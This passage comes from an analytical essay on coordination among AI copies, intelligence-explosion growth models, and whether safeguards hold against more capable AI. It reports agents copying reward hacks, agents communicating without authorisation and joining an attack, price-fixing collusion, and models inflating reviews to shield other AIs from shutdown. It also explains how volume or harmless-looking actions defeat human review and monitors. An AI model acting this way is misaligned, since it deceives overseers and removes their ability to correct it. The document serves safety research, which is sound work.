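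Pooling would also keep the copies alike. Averaging gives every copy the same weights while retaining part of their experience, whereas deletion prevents drift by discarding experience. Copies that synchronised every hour, as Bostrom imagined, could adapt to new circumstances and stay united. They would have to synchronise often, because averaging works poorly once models have become very different.

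Companies use this method during training, when many machines process different data for the same model. But Genewein and colleagues describe today's systems as having frozen parameters, meaning their weights don't change while they work, and list learning on the job among the problems researchers are still trying to solve. Deployed copies therefore share what they find by writing messages and notes, much as people do, but faster.

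Anthropic's tests show how much can get lost this way. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent knew only some of the facts that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of other models managed only 17–36%, which is worse than chance. If pooled weights carried those facts reliably, the groups would not have this problem.

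### Cheating that spreads

The best evidence on how agents influence each other comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

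When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in every condition.

Agents seem to have copied partly because they took the earlier acceptance as permission. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Since most agents still copied, many may simply have been using a method that worked.

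Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. Over three further rounds, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% where honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings. On the next problem, every agent in the networks followed the rule.

The cheating looks more like imitation than conspiracy. No agent needed its neighbours to cheat or gained anything when they did. If the agents had planned together to cheat, we would expect some of them to continue on the next problem. Still, a habit that spreads through a population can do damage without a common plan.

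*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated without authorisation in July 2026, and that 700 joined an attack on another company. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson distinguishes two possible explanations for such events. The agents may be schemers that share a hidden goal and wait for a signal, or they may all go wrong together because something in their situation affects them in the same way. Anderson considers this second kind, correlated failure, less dangerous than coordinated scheming but thinks that AI companies underestimate it. Even if a company ruled out scheming by showing that its model had no lasting hostile goal, a large group of copies could still suddenly turn on the company.

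Agents can also cooperate for selfish reasons. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. A price-fixing agreement is a public good for the sellers, and any of them could have profited by undercutting it. The agreement held in a group of eight or fewer, which is consistent with Olson's theory, but it might not hold among millions.

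Agents may also collude less than their messages suggest. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested teams in which some members could form a coalition against the team's goal. It found that agents often planned to collude in their messages but then acted otherwise.

### The costs and benefits of being alike

Human conspiracies tend to leak. If each of a thousand conspirators has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of going to the police, the secret has a 37% chance of surviving. With ten thousand conspirators, it has almost none. If identical copies in the same situation always made the same choice, the secret would have a 99.9% chance of surviving, however many copies knew it. Real copies fall between these cases because their situations differ. But Anderson notes that there is no evidence so far that any agent in the July incident tried to report or stop the others.

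The copies' similarity also helps defenders who find a weakness. Suppose a countermeasure, such as a message that makes an AI abandon its plan, has a 20% chance of working on any given AI. Ten such countermeasures would leave about 107 of a thousand AIs active if the AIs had unrelated weaknesses. If the thousand were identical copies, there would be an 89% chance that at least one countermeasure would stop them all and an 11% chance that none would stop any. Identical copies therefore make the outcome riskier for both sides. Defenders who could survive about a hundred hostile AIs but not a thousand would rather face the varied group.

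Copies can also ruin their own plans by thinking alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their work the same name. In another, agents competing for a limited computer system sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. Discussion doesn't always help. *The Cost of Consensus*, by Bertalanič and Fortuna, found that copies of one model often amplified each other's errors when they debated.

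Defenders also would not need to turn most of the copies against the conspiracy. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2026) simulated agents that shared a limited resource. Cooperative agents lasted all 12 rounds without overusing it, but uncooperative behaviour could cause a collapse within one to seven rounds. A conspiracy might be as fragile if a few copies had drifted from the common goal.

### AIs from different developers

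A monitor built from a different model is less likely to share the blind spots of the AI it watches, so Anderson recommends monitors from other developers. Vaid's results lend this some support. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while most agents running on OpenAI's models cheated in the same position. But Vaid also mentions a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A company would therefore have to test its monitor in the setting where the monitor will be used.

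Different models might also protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests of seven models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The tests suggest that an AI manager may inflate another agent's review if a bad one could lead to that agent's shutdown. This is far from joining a revolt, but a model that does it would be an unreliable monitor of other AIs.

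Shulman suggests one way that AIs from rival developers might come to trust each other. Two superorganisms could form joint teams to inspect each other for treaty breaches, and regularly restore the inspectors from saved files so that they carried no secrets home. Each side would have to let the other examine its computers, and the AIs would have to set this up before people noticed. Sotala adds that coalitions of digital minds might hold each other in check for a long time until a breakthrough upset the balance, so a period of rivalry would not prove that people were safe.

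Human-level copies could cooperate in any of these ways, sharing a goal or pooling their weights as easily as more intelligent copies could. Greater intelligence might matter more when AIs' aims conflict, because it would help them find a bargain they would all keep. Mythos 5's record of truces fits this, but Anthropic found that more capable models were not consistently better at making peace, and some locked out their rivals before negotiating.

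### An experiment to separate coordination from similarity

If a thousand copies break a rule at the same moment, they may have agreed to do it or may just have reacted alike. A task that requires them to act differently would help distinguish the two. Researchers could put ten copies in a simulated office with ten jobs, where a forbidden shortcut works only if each copy takes a different job. Copies that only thought alike would tend to choose the same job. Even if each chose at random, they would fill all ten jobs only about once in 2,800 attempts. One job should lower the score of the copy that takes it, to test whether any copy will make a sacrifice for the others.

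Vaid randomly assigned agents to see different records, and researchers could do the same here with messages. Some teams would have no messages, some could talk freely, and some would see only messages from another team that had used the shortcut. The researchers would shuffle the jobs between teams, so the other team's messages would provide encouragement and an example but no usable plan.

If copies tried the shortcut just as often after reading another team's messages, imitation would be enough to explain why they broke the rule. If teams that could talk regularly filled all ten jobs, and a copy accepted the one that left it worse off, similarity couldn't explain their coordination. Researchers could then repeat the test with models from several developers. If mixed teams did as well as teams of copies, rivalry between developers would offer people much less protection.

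## Whether self-improvement makes the human level a brief stage

Copies of a human-level AI that do AI research might become more capable over a year, unlike copies that do office work, because better software lets the same chips run more copies, or faster ones, and this larger or faster workforce can then improve the software again. If this feedback loop is strong, human-level AI might last only a few months before something far more capable replaces it. If it is weak, people could have years to study human-level copies before anything stronger arrives.

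### The speed explosion

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the simplest version of the loop in 1985, and Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 1996. Computers had long doubled in speed about every two years. Suppose AIs take over the research that keeps this going. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point the computers would be infinitely fast.

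The argument doesn't depend on exact doublings. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a later version by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which the *n*th generation of computers only needs to be *n*² times as fast as the first. The generations then take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the total grows without limit and the explosion never happens.

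Chips get harder to improve, but at the historical rate this would make little difference. The eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites means each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. Each doubling in Solomonoff's story would then take 57% as long as the last instead of 50%, and the total time would rise from four years to about 4.7.

Any step that faster thinking cannot shorten is a bigger problem. If building factories and making chips takes six months of every generation, the first four doublings take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, and no later doubling can take less than six. Speed would eventually quadruple every year, which is very fast but far from infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts limits of this kind on every route to better AI. One round of improvement can take decades for a new way of printing chips, months for a better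 training method, and seconds for a change to the software around a model. The fastest rounds affect only a small part of the system, so they soon run out of things to improve.

### More researchers on the same chips

Recent models avoid the factories by keeping the number of chips fixed and asking how far better software could go alone. Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work each chip can do, and let *K* be the amount of hardware. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is proportional to *A* × *K*, since doubling either one doubles the number of copies. The model, which adapts one that the economist Charles Jones built for human researchers in 1995, is then

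growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(−*β*) × (*A* × *K*)^*λ*

where *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent *λ*, which Ord also used for his swarms, describes how well research divides among researchers. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done in a month. A hundred times as many researchers would make progress 16 times as fast at *λ* = 0.6, but about three times as fast at *λ* = 0.25. Ord's estimates correspond to a *λ* of about 0.5 to 0.7.

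The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At *β* = 0.5, each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate falls to 71% of what it was if the workforce stays the same size.

With hardware fixed, growth accelerates if *r* = *λ*/*β* is greater than 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. Suppose *β* is 0.5. If *r* is 1.2 (so *λ* is 0.6), each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. If *r* is 0.5 (so *λ* is 0.25), each takes about 1.19 times as long.

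The small differences between those ratios compound. The table shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain in efficiency, would take with *β* held at 0.5.

| First doubling | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 12.3 years | 5 years | 3.7 years |
| One month | 2.1 years | 10 months | 7.5 months |

The initial speed of progress matters at least as much as whether *r* exceeds 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and that full automation of AI research might reduce this to a month or two because so many more researchers would be at work. If they are right, efficiency could grow a thousandfold in two to four years even if *r* is slightly below 1 and each doubling takes slightly longer than the last.

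For a given value of *r*, the pace of improvement can also change gradually or sharply, depending on *λ*. Eth and Davidson set *λ* to 1 in their own projections, which they acknowledge exaggerates both speeding up and slowing down. With that setting, if *r* is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If *r* is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

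### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI automates anything by comparing how fast software efficiency has improved with how fast cumulative research has grown. If each doubling of cumulative research has produced two doublings of efficiency, *r* is 2. Most of the estimates that Eth and Davidson collected come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
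| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solving logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms of all kinds | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant to advanced AI. Epoch AI measured how much the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard fell between 2012 and 2022, and estimated research effort from the number of people publishing papers in the field. The plausible range for *r* was 0.8 to 2.4, so the data do not rule out self-improvement slowing down. The estimate for algorithms of all kinds is even cruder, because it compares a median improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States.

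Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate of *r*. They do so because techniques applied after a model's main training might double it, as might new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. Their best guess is that *r* is between 1 and 4. Without these adjustments, the evidence for and against acceleration would be much more evenly balanced, and the factor of two for new abilities is hard to check because nobody has measured them.

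A more recent estimate puts *r* at 1, almost exactly on the borderline. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes algorithms to have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort, which includes computing power for experiments as well as people, also tripled. Other studies it lists put the yearly gain from algorithms anywhere from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still tripled each year, those figures would imply an *r* of about 0.4 or 2.1.

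AI can also speed up its own development through economic loops, in which companies spend the money it earns on more chips and data. The 2026 economic model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek includes these loops. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the strengths of the separate loops add up. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops 0.5, progress would accelerate, although neither would be enough alone. The economic loops are slower, however, because they depend on building data centres.

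### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Estimates of *r* apply to a future in which AI does all the research. The loop is weaker while people still do some of the research, because better AI speeds up only the part that AI does. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply *r* by how much research effort rises as models become more capable, and by how much more capable models become as software improves. If the product is greater than 1, progress speeds up without any extra people or chips.

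They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, progress slows unless each 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which means roughly 15% more research effort per point.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Staff at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Even if that is true, it amounts to a productivity gain of only 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop needs.

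Naam tentatively estimates that the loop is weaker still, at between a tenth and a fifth of the necessary strength. Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives similar results with more modest reports of productivity. A survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would make the loop between about a seventh and a quarter as strong as it has to be. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, which also points to the lower figures.

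Naam also notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, or about 7% for each doubling of tokens. The comparison may be unfair, since researchers also use AI to write code and analyse results, and a shortage of chips could have limited the number of experiments. But the figures fit Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that repetition and waste will increase as developers add agents, so progress will look more linear than exponential.

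These figures are all averages over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain at Anthropic had come in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points would have added about 19%, and the loop would already be strong enough. The two-year average would be the same if the loop had been weak throughout. Companies could tell the two cases apart by measuring how much each new model added to their research when they introduced it.

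### Whether experiments need more chips

AI research depends heavily on experiments, which also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 to train the final versions of models and 90% for experimental runs. The number of chips also rose throughout the period used to estimate *r*, so some of the progress that Eth and Davidson attribute to researchers may have come from hardware.

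How much this matters depends on whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Demirer and colleagues found a value of 0.25 for AI-written code and human effort in their study of software. The table shows how much research would increase if a company had far more researchers but no more computing power for experiments, assuming the two start with equal weight.

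| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times as many researchers | A million times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times the research | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |

Progress has a ceiling that no number of researchers can break through only if the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. If companies readily switch to whichever becomes cheaper, one can replace the other. But Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive, so the elasticity, which is the most important number in this dispute, is still unknown.

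Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think the ceiling is high or absent. Software that reduces the computing power needed to train AI also reduces the amount needed for experiments, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them every year. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. Plentiful AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, find bugs beforehand and stop each run as soon as the result was clear. They could also concentrate on work that needs little computing power, such as improving a model's instructions and tools.

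The first of these replies is the most important because it would remove the bottleneck rather than just ease it, but it works only if experiments can stay small while models get better. Eth and Davidson admit in a footnote that researchers trying to improve a hypothetical GPT-12 might learn little from a model the size of GPT-3 and have to train something close to a GPT-10. Experiments would then grow along with the models, and cheaper training might not let a company run more of them.

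There is some evidence that size matters in this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that recent algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. They illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *T* is the computing power for training. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further has no effect unless *T* also increases. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a strict limit, but even a softer one would mean that software could not keep improving AI for long on fixed hardware.

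Companies could settle much of this dispute by randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and seeing which made more difference. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making this experiment cheaper by using AI agents in place of extra people. Companies could also ask their research managers, which would be cheaper still, how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone barely helped but doubling both nearly doubled progress, computing power would be a real bottleneck.

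### How much AI research AI does in 2026

The companies publish figures on how far they have automated their own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the main ones.

| Measure | Company and date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that AI wrote | Anthropic, November 2026 | Over 90% |
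| Share of research work in which AI does at least large pieces under close direction | Anthropic, 2026 | Over 90% |
| Share in which AI does most of a task from a general request | Anthropic, August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| Agents doing research and engineering at any one time | Anthropic, August 2026 | About 30,000 |
| Days of agent work for each day of human work in research | OpenAI, November 2026 | 5.7 |

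The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is the most striking, because it measures responsibility as well as output. It comes from a six-level scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level that the 26% refers to, people still approve the results and choose the overall direction of research. In one Anthropic project, though, the agents designed every experiment, and choosing the direction was the only meaningful task left for a person.

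The other figures are easy to overinterpret. Pistillo and colleagues warn that counts of code and working days may measure quantity instead of quality, and that it is uncertain how these counts relate to research progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, proposes better ways to track this automation. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how much computing power agents can spend on experiments without asking anyone, and whether AI leads every task in a line of research.

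Judgement about what to try next may be the last part of research to automate, and AI is improving at that too. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 did better half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did better 64% of the time. But these were individual decisions, and running a research programme for a year also requires noticing when the whole approach is wrong.

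The best evidence would be faster progress in the models themselves. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably contributing. This doesn't establish that the loop is accelerating on its own, because Anthropic also gained people and chips over the same period.

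Anthropic also reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so without the waiting they could finish in a fifth of the time. That is a strong incentive to remove people from the process, and it grows as the models get faster. Pistillo and colleagues say that the companies expect AI to be building its own successors, without human involvement, in 2027 or 2028.

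Even full automation would not guarantee the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. If *r* were below 1, progress would jump to a higher speed when AI took over the research and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a growth spurt, in which AI quickly improves the parts of the process that are easy to check and then stalls on the rest. For example, if two steps in running a model each use half the computing power, making one perfectly efficient only doubles overall efficiency.

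### Time to react

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute is already growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take three years even if AI never improved itself. The software loop could shorten that to ten months or less if the first doubling took a month and later ones took no longer. Governments might be able to agree on rules and test them in three years, but almost certainly not in ten months.

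*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people would then face a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions, such as those about new weapons and the rights of digital minds, and could not leave all of them to later, wiser AI. Progress doesn't have to accelerate for this to happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that if AI simply made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress. The speedup would also make each new model a bigger step from the one before, so developers would learn less from models that were dangerous enough to be informative but too weak to defeat them.

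Faster self-improvement would also make rival AIs less likely to keep each other in check. If software efficiency doubles every six months, a company with a three-month lead has software about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the company's software eight times as efficient.

But a fast passage through the human level would not show that the threat at the end is different in kind. In the growth model, *A* measures how many copies the chips can run, which is why *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests calling the result a labour explosion. Karnofsky's formula implied that a leading developer in 2026 could run about 320,000 human-level copies. Ten doublings of efficiency would raise that to about 320 million, the population he feared, without adding chips or making any copy cleverer. This would be the danger Karnofsky described,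 but people would have far less time to prepare for it.

Developers would probably use some of the gains to build better minds as well. Even so, the loop might improve AI unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter elsewhere, and show that the narrow abilities could improve quickly while the broad ones lagged. This is most likely if persuasion and political strategy remain harder to check than AI research. The loop could also stop early for lack of suitable data, or because neural networks reach their limits well below what intelligence in general allows. An intelligence explosion could therefore end within a year without producing superintelligence.

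Companies could check whether self-improvement was producing better thinking, or only faster thinking and more copies, by testing each new model against many copies of the previous one on hacking, strategy and persuasion tasks. These tests might take several weeks, and if self-improvement were fast enough, the next model would be ready before they finished.

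## Whether defences that hold against human-level AI fail against superintelligence

A new model that beats a thousand copies of its predecessor at hacking adds a new danger only if it gets past defences that would have stopped the copies. An attacker can overwhelm some defences with volume, for example by giving reviewers more work than they have time to check. Other defences fail only when the attacker has an idea the defenders did not, such as a mathematical shortcut for breaking a cipher. Human-level copies can produce as much volume as their hardware allows, so whether a better model adds a new danger depends mostly on whether it would find ideas that no number of those copies could.

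### Volume and novelty

Suppose an AI needs to take ten harmful actions to steal a company's money, and a human reviewer has an 80% chance of recognising each one they check. If the reviewers check every action, the AI's chance of getting all ten past them is about one in ten million. If the AI does so much ordinary work that they can check only 1% of its actions, the chance rises to 92%. The reviewers are as skilled as before, and the company can restore the defence by hiring more of them, automating some checks or giving the AI less to do.

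The AI could do nearly as well without any extra volume if it found harmful actions that looked harmless. If reviewers look at everything but recognise each harmful action only 1% of the time, the AI gets past them 90% of the time. Adding reviewers then helps only if they notice different things, because people who lack the same piece of knowledge will all approve the same action.

The contrast is far greater with ciphers. Anyone can break a cipher by trying every key, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If each of Karnofsky's 320 million copies had a machine that tested a billion keys a second, they would need about 17 trillion years on average to find the right key. The defender could double that time by adding one bit to the key. But if someone found a shortcut that left only 2⁶⁰ keys worth trying, the same machines would finish in under four seconds.

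| Defence | Can volume alone defeat it? | What kind of novelty would defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Yes, once there is more work than people can read | Harm that the reviewers do not recognise |
| Monitoring by AI | Only if the attacker has far more computing power than the defender | Harm that the monitor does not recognise |
| Repairing known flaws | Yes, if attackers find unrepaired machines before the owners repair them | A flaw nobody knew about |
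| A cipher with a long key | No | A weakness in its mathematics |
| A proof that software is secure | No | An attack that the proof's assumptions leave out |
| A judge's understanding | Partly, by exhausting the judge | A false argument that the judge cannot see through |

Human-level AI might also defeat the defences in the last three rows, because its copies can search for the shortcut as well as for the key. People have often broken ciphers with new ideas.

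### Familiar attacks at greater speed

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, published an assessment of recent attacks. The NCSC had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out a break-in (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Developers created these frameworks for security testing, but attackers run them on cheap open models or on access they buy from illegal resellers. One framework, Artex, was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission.

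The NCSC found that attackers with these tools worked faster than those without them, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and spent little. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacks. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

This is a difference in degree, though a large one. Suppose a company has 20 forgotten access keys, and human attackers have a 1% chance of finding each one in a given year. The company has an 18% chance of a break-in that year. The NCSC says AI can find such a key in minutes, which would make a break-in almost certain. But if the company had deleted all 20 keys, neither kind of attacker could find one. The NCSC had earlier predicted this pattern, with AI increasing the number of attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes.

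The assessment is less informative about stronger AI. The attackers often used cheap models, and their activity was noisy enough for defenders to detect easily. The NCSC warned that this might change if later frameworks prioritise stealth.

A week later, the NCSC sounded more worried in its post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the test had no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to connect less to the internet and install security updates within hours.

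A flaw that nobody planted may be new to the defenders, but skilled human hackers find such flaws too. The agency's advice was also a stricter version of what it already recommended, so the agency apparently still expected established defences to work if people applied them fast enough.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

An organisation can follow all good security practice and still depend on a cipher with weak mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for people who already share a secret key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

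On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had each found flaws in some of the cryptographic algorithms the internet relies on while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they have existed since the algorithms were designed. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but said there was no immediate threat to the public.

This is much closer to a difference in kind than the attacks the NCSC described in November, because even perfect security maintenance would not have removed the weaknesses, but it does not prove one. The companies have not disclosed how many copies took part, how long they worked or how much the human researchers contributed. Many copies of a weaker model might have found the same weaknesses, just as they might have found some of the year's mathematical proofs. Both companies succeeded within a few months,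 so other developers may not be far behind.

The discoveries also sped up a planned defence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already had standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics because quantum computers threaten the older methods. The new weaknesses do not affect these standards. The two companies reported their findings to the US government, and on December 2 it urged organisations to switch sooner. Eight large technology companies supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

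A new idea defeated one defence, but people had already prepared another for a different danger. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), had written in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was already changing its ciphers. He made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine every hard problem that ciphers could rely on. He also mentioned Minicrypt, a hypothetical world in which people who share a secret key can communicate privately, but public-key cryptography, which lets strangers do so, is impossible.

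If breaking a cipher really takes 2¹²⁸ steps, that is a mathematical fact that would limit a superintelligence too. But people trust most ciphers because attempts to break them have failed, and those failures don't show whether a cipher has no shortcut or has one that is too difficult for humans to find. Other assumptions about hard problems are already in doubt. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations, produced with AI, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. A superintelligence might therefore be able to break every cipher now in use, or it might be unable to break any of the good ones.

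Even a good replacement for an encryption method cannot protect data that someone has already copied. A thief can keep the encrypted files and read them once a shortcut for breaking the old method becomes available.

### The evaluation problem

People can verify that an attack has broken a cipher by checking whether it recovers the secret, but most of what AI produces has no such test. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, meaning that people cannot check work beyond their understanding at the pace AI produces it.

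The pace of AI output alone would overwhelm human reviewers. If each of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 research and engineering agents wrote 50 tokens a second without stopping, keeping up would take nearly 190,000 people reading 8 tokens a second around the clock, or almost 800,000 people in full-time jobs. The same would be true of strictly human-level agents, because the problem is volume. Other AIs can help with it because they read far faster than people do.

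It is harder to give human researchers the understanding they need to check an AI's work. Suppose an AI proposes a new way to train its successor. Researchers can try the method and see that the successor scores higher on their tests. But if they don't understand why the method works, they can't tell whether it also gives the successor a goal they would reject. Another month helps only if they can learn what they are missing in that time.

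Research on oversight generally finds that weaker overseers catch fewer of a system's errors and deceptions as the gap in ability widens. MIRI, which sees no ceiling on AI ability at the human level, expects that gap to become very large. Developers could try to keep each gap small by having people check an AI slightly better than themselves, which then checks a slightly better one, and so on. But errors accumulate along such a chain. If each of ten links independently works 95% of the time and a single failure makes the whole chain fail, the chain works only about 60% of the time.

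If a computer can check the work against an exact requirement, as Lean does with proofs, developers can avoid the problem. This defence could hold even against a superintelligence if the requirement leaves out nothing important. Exact requirements are much harder to write for a good law, an honest report or a safe successor.

### Safety that depends on weakness

Developers know little about how well their safeguards would hold against even human-level AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers whether its models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, or unintended aims. Its argument starts with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the skills they would need to do harm unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's implications for cybersecurity, notes that the company nevertheless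 raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report, so it offers an informed opinion of Anthropic's argument but does not test its safeguards.

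If AI models have been too weak to cause a catastrophe, the absence of one is poor evidence that the safeguards work. As an illustration, a model might have a 5% chance of being seriously misaligned, a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it is, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.025%. If the model were certain to be able to cause a catastrophe and the other odds stayed the same, the risk would rise a hundredfold to 2.5%. It might rise further, because a more capable model would probably also be better at evading the safeguards.

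Developers may not notice when a model's limited ability stops protecting them. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but would have needed harder ones to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly as models get larger.

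None of this is specific to superintelligence, because human-level models with good covert skills would remove the same protection and leave developers relying on safeguards that have rarely faced a capable opponent. The defence test depends on some defences holding against human-level AI, and METR's review gives little reason to assume they will. If they do, developers will have had some practice before what Yudkowsky regards as the single critical attempt.

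### When defenders can keep up

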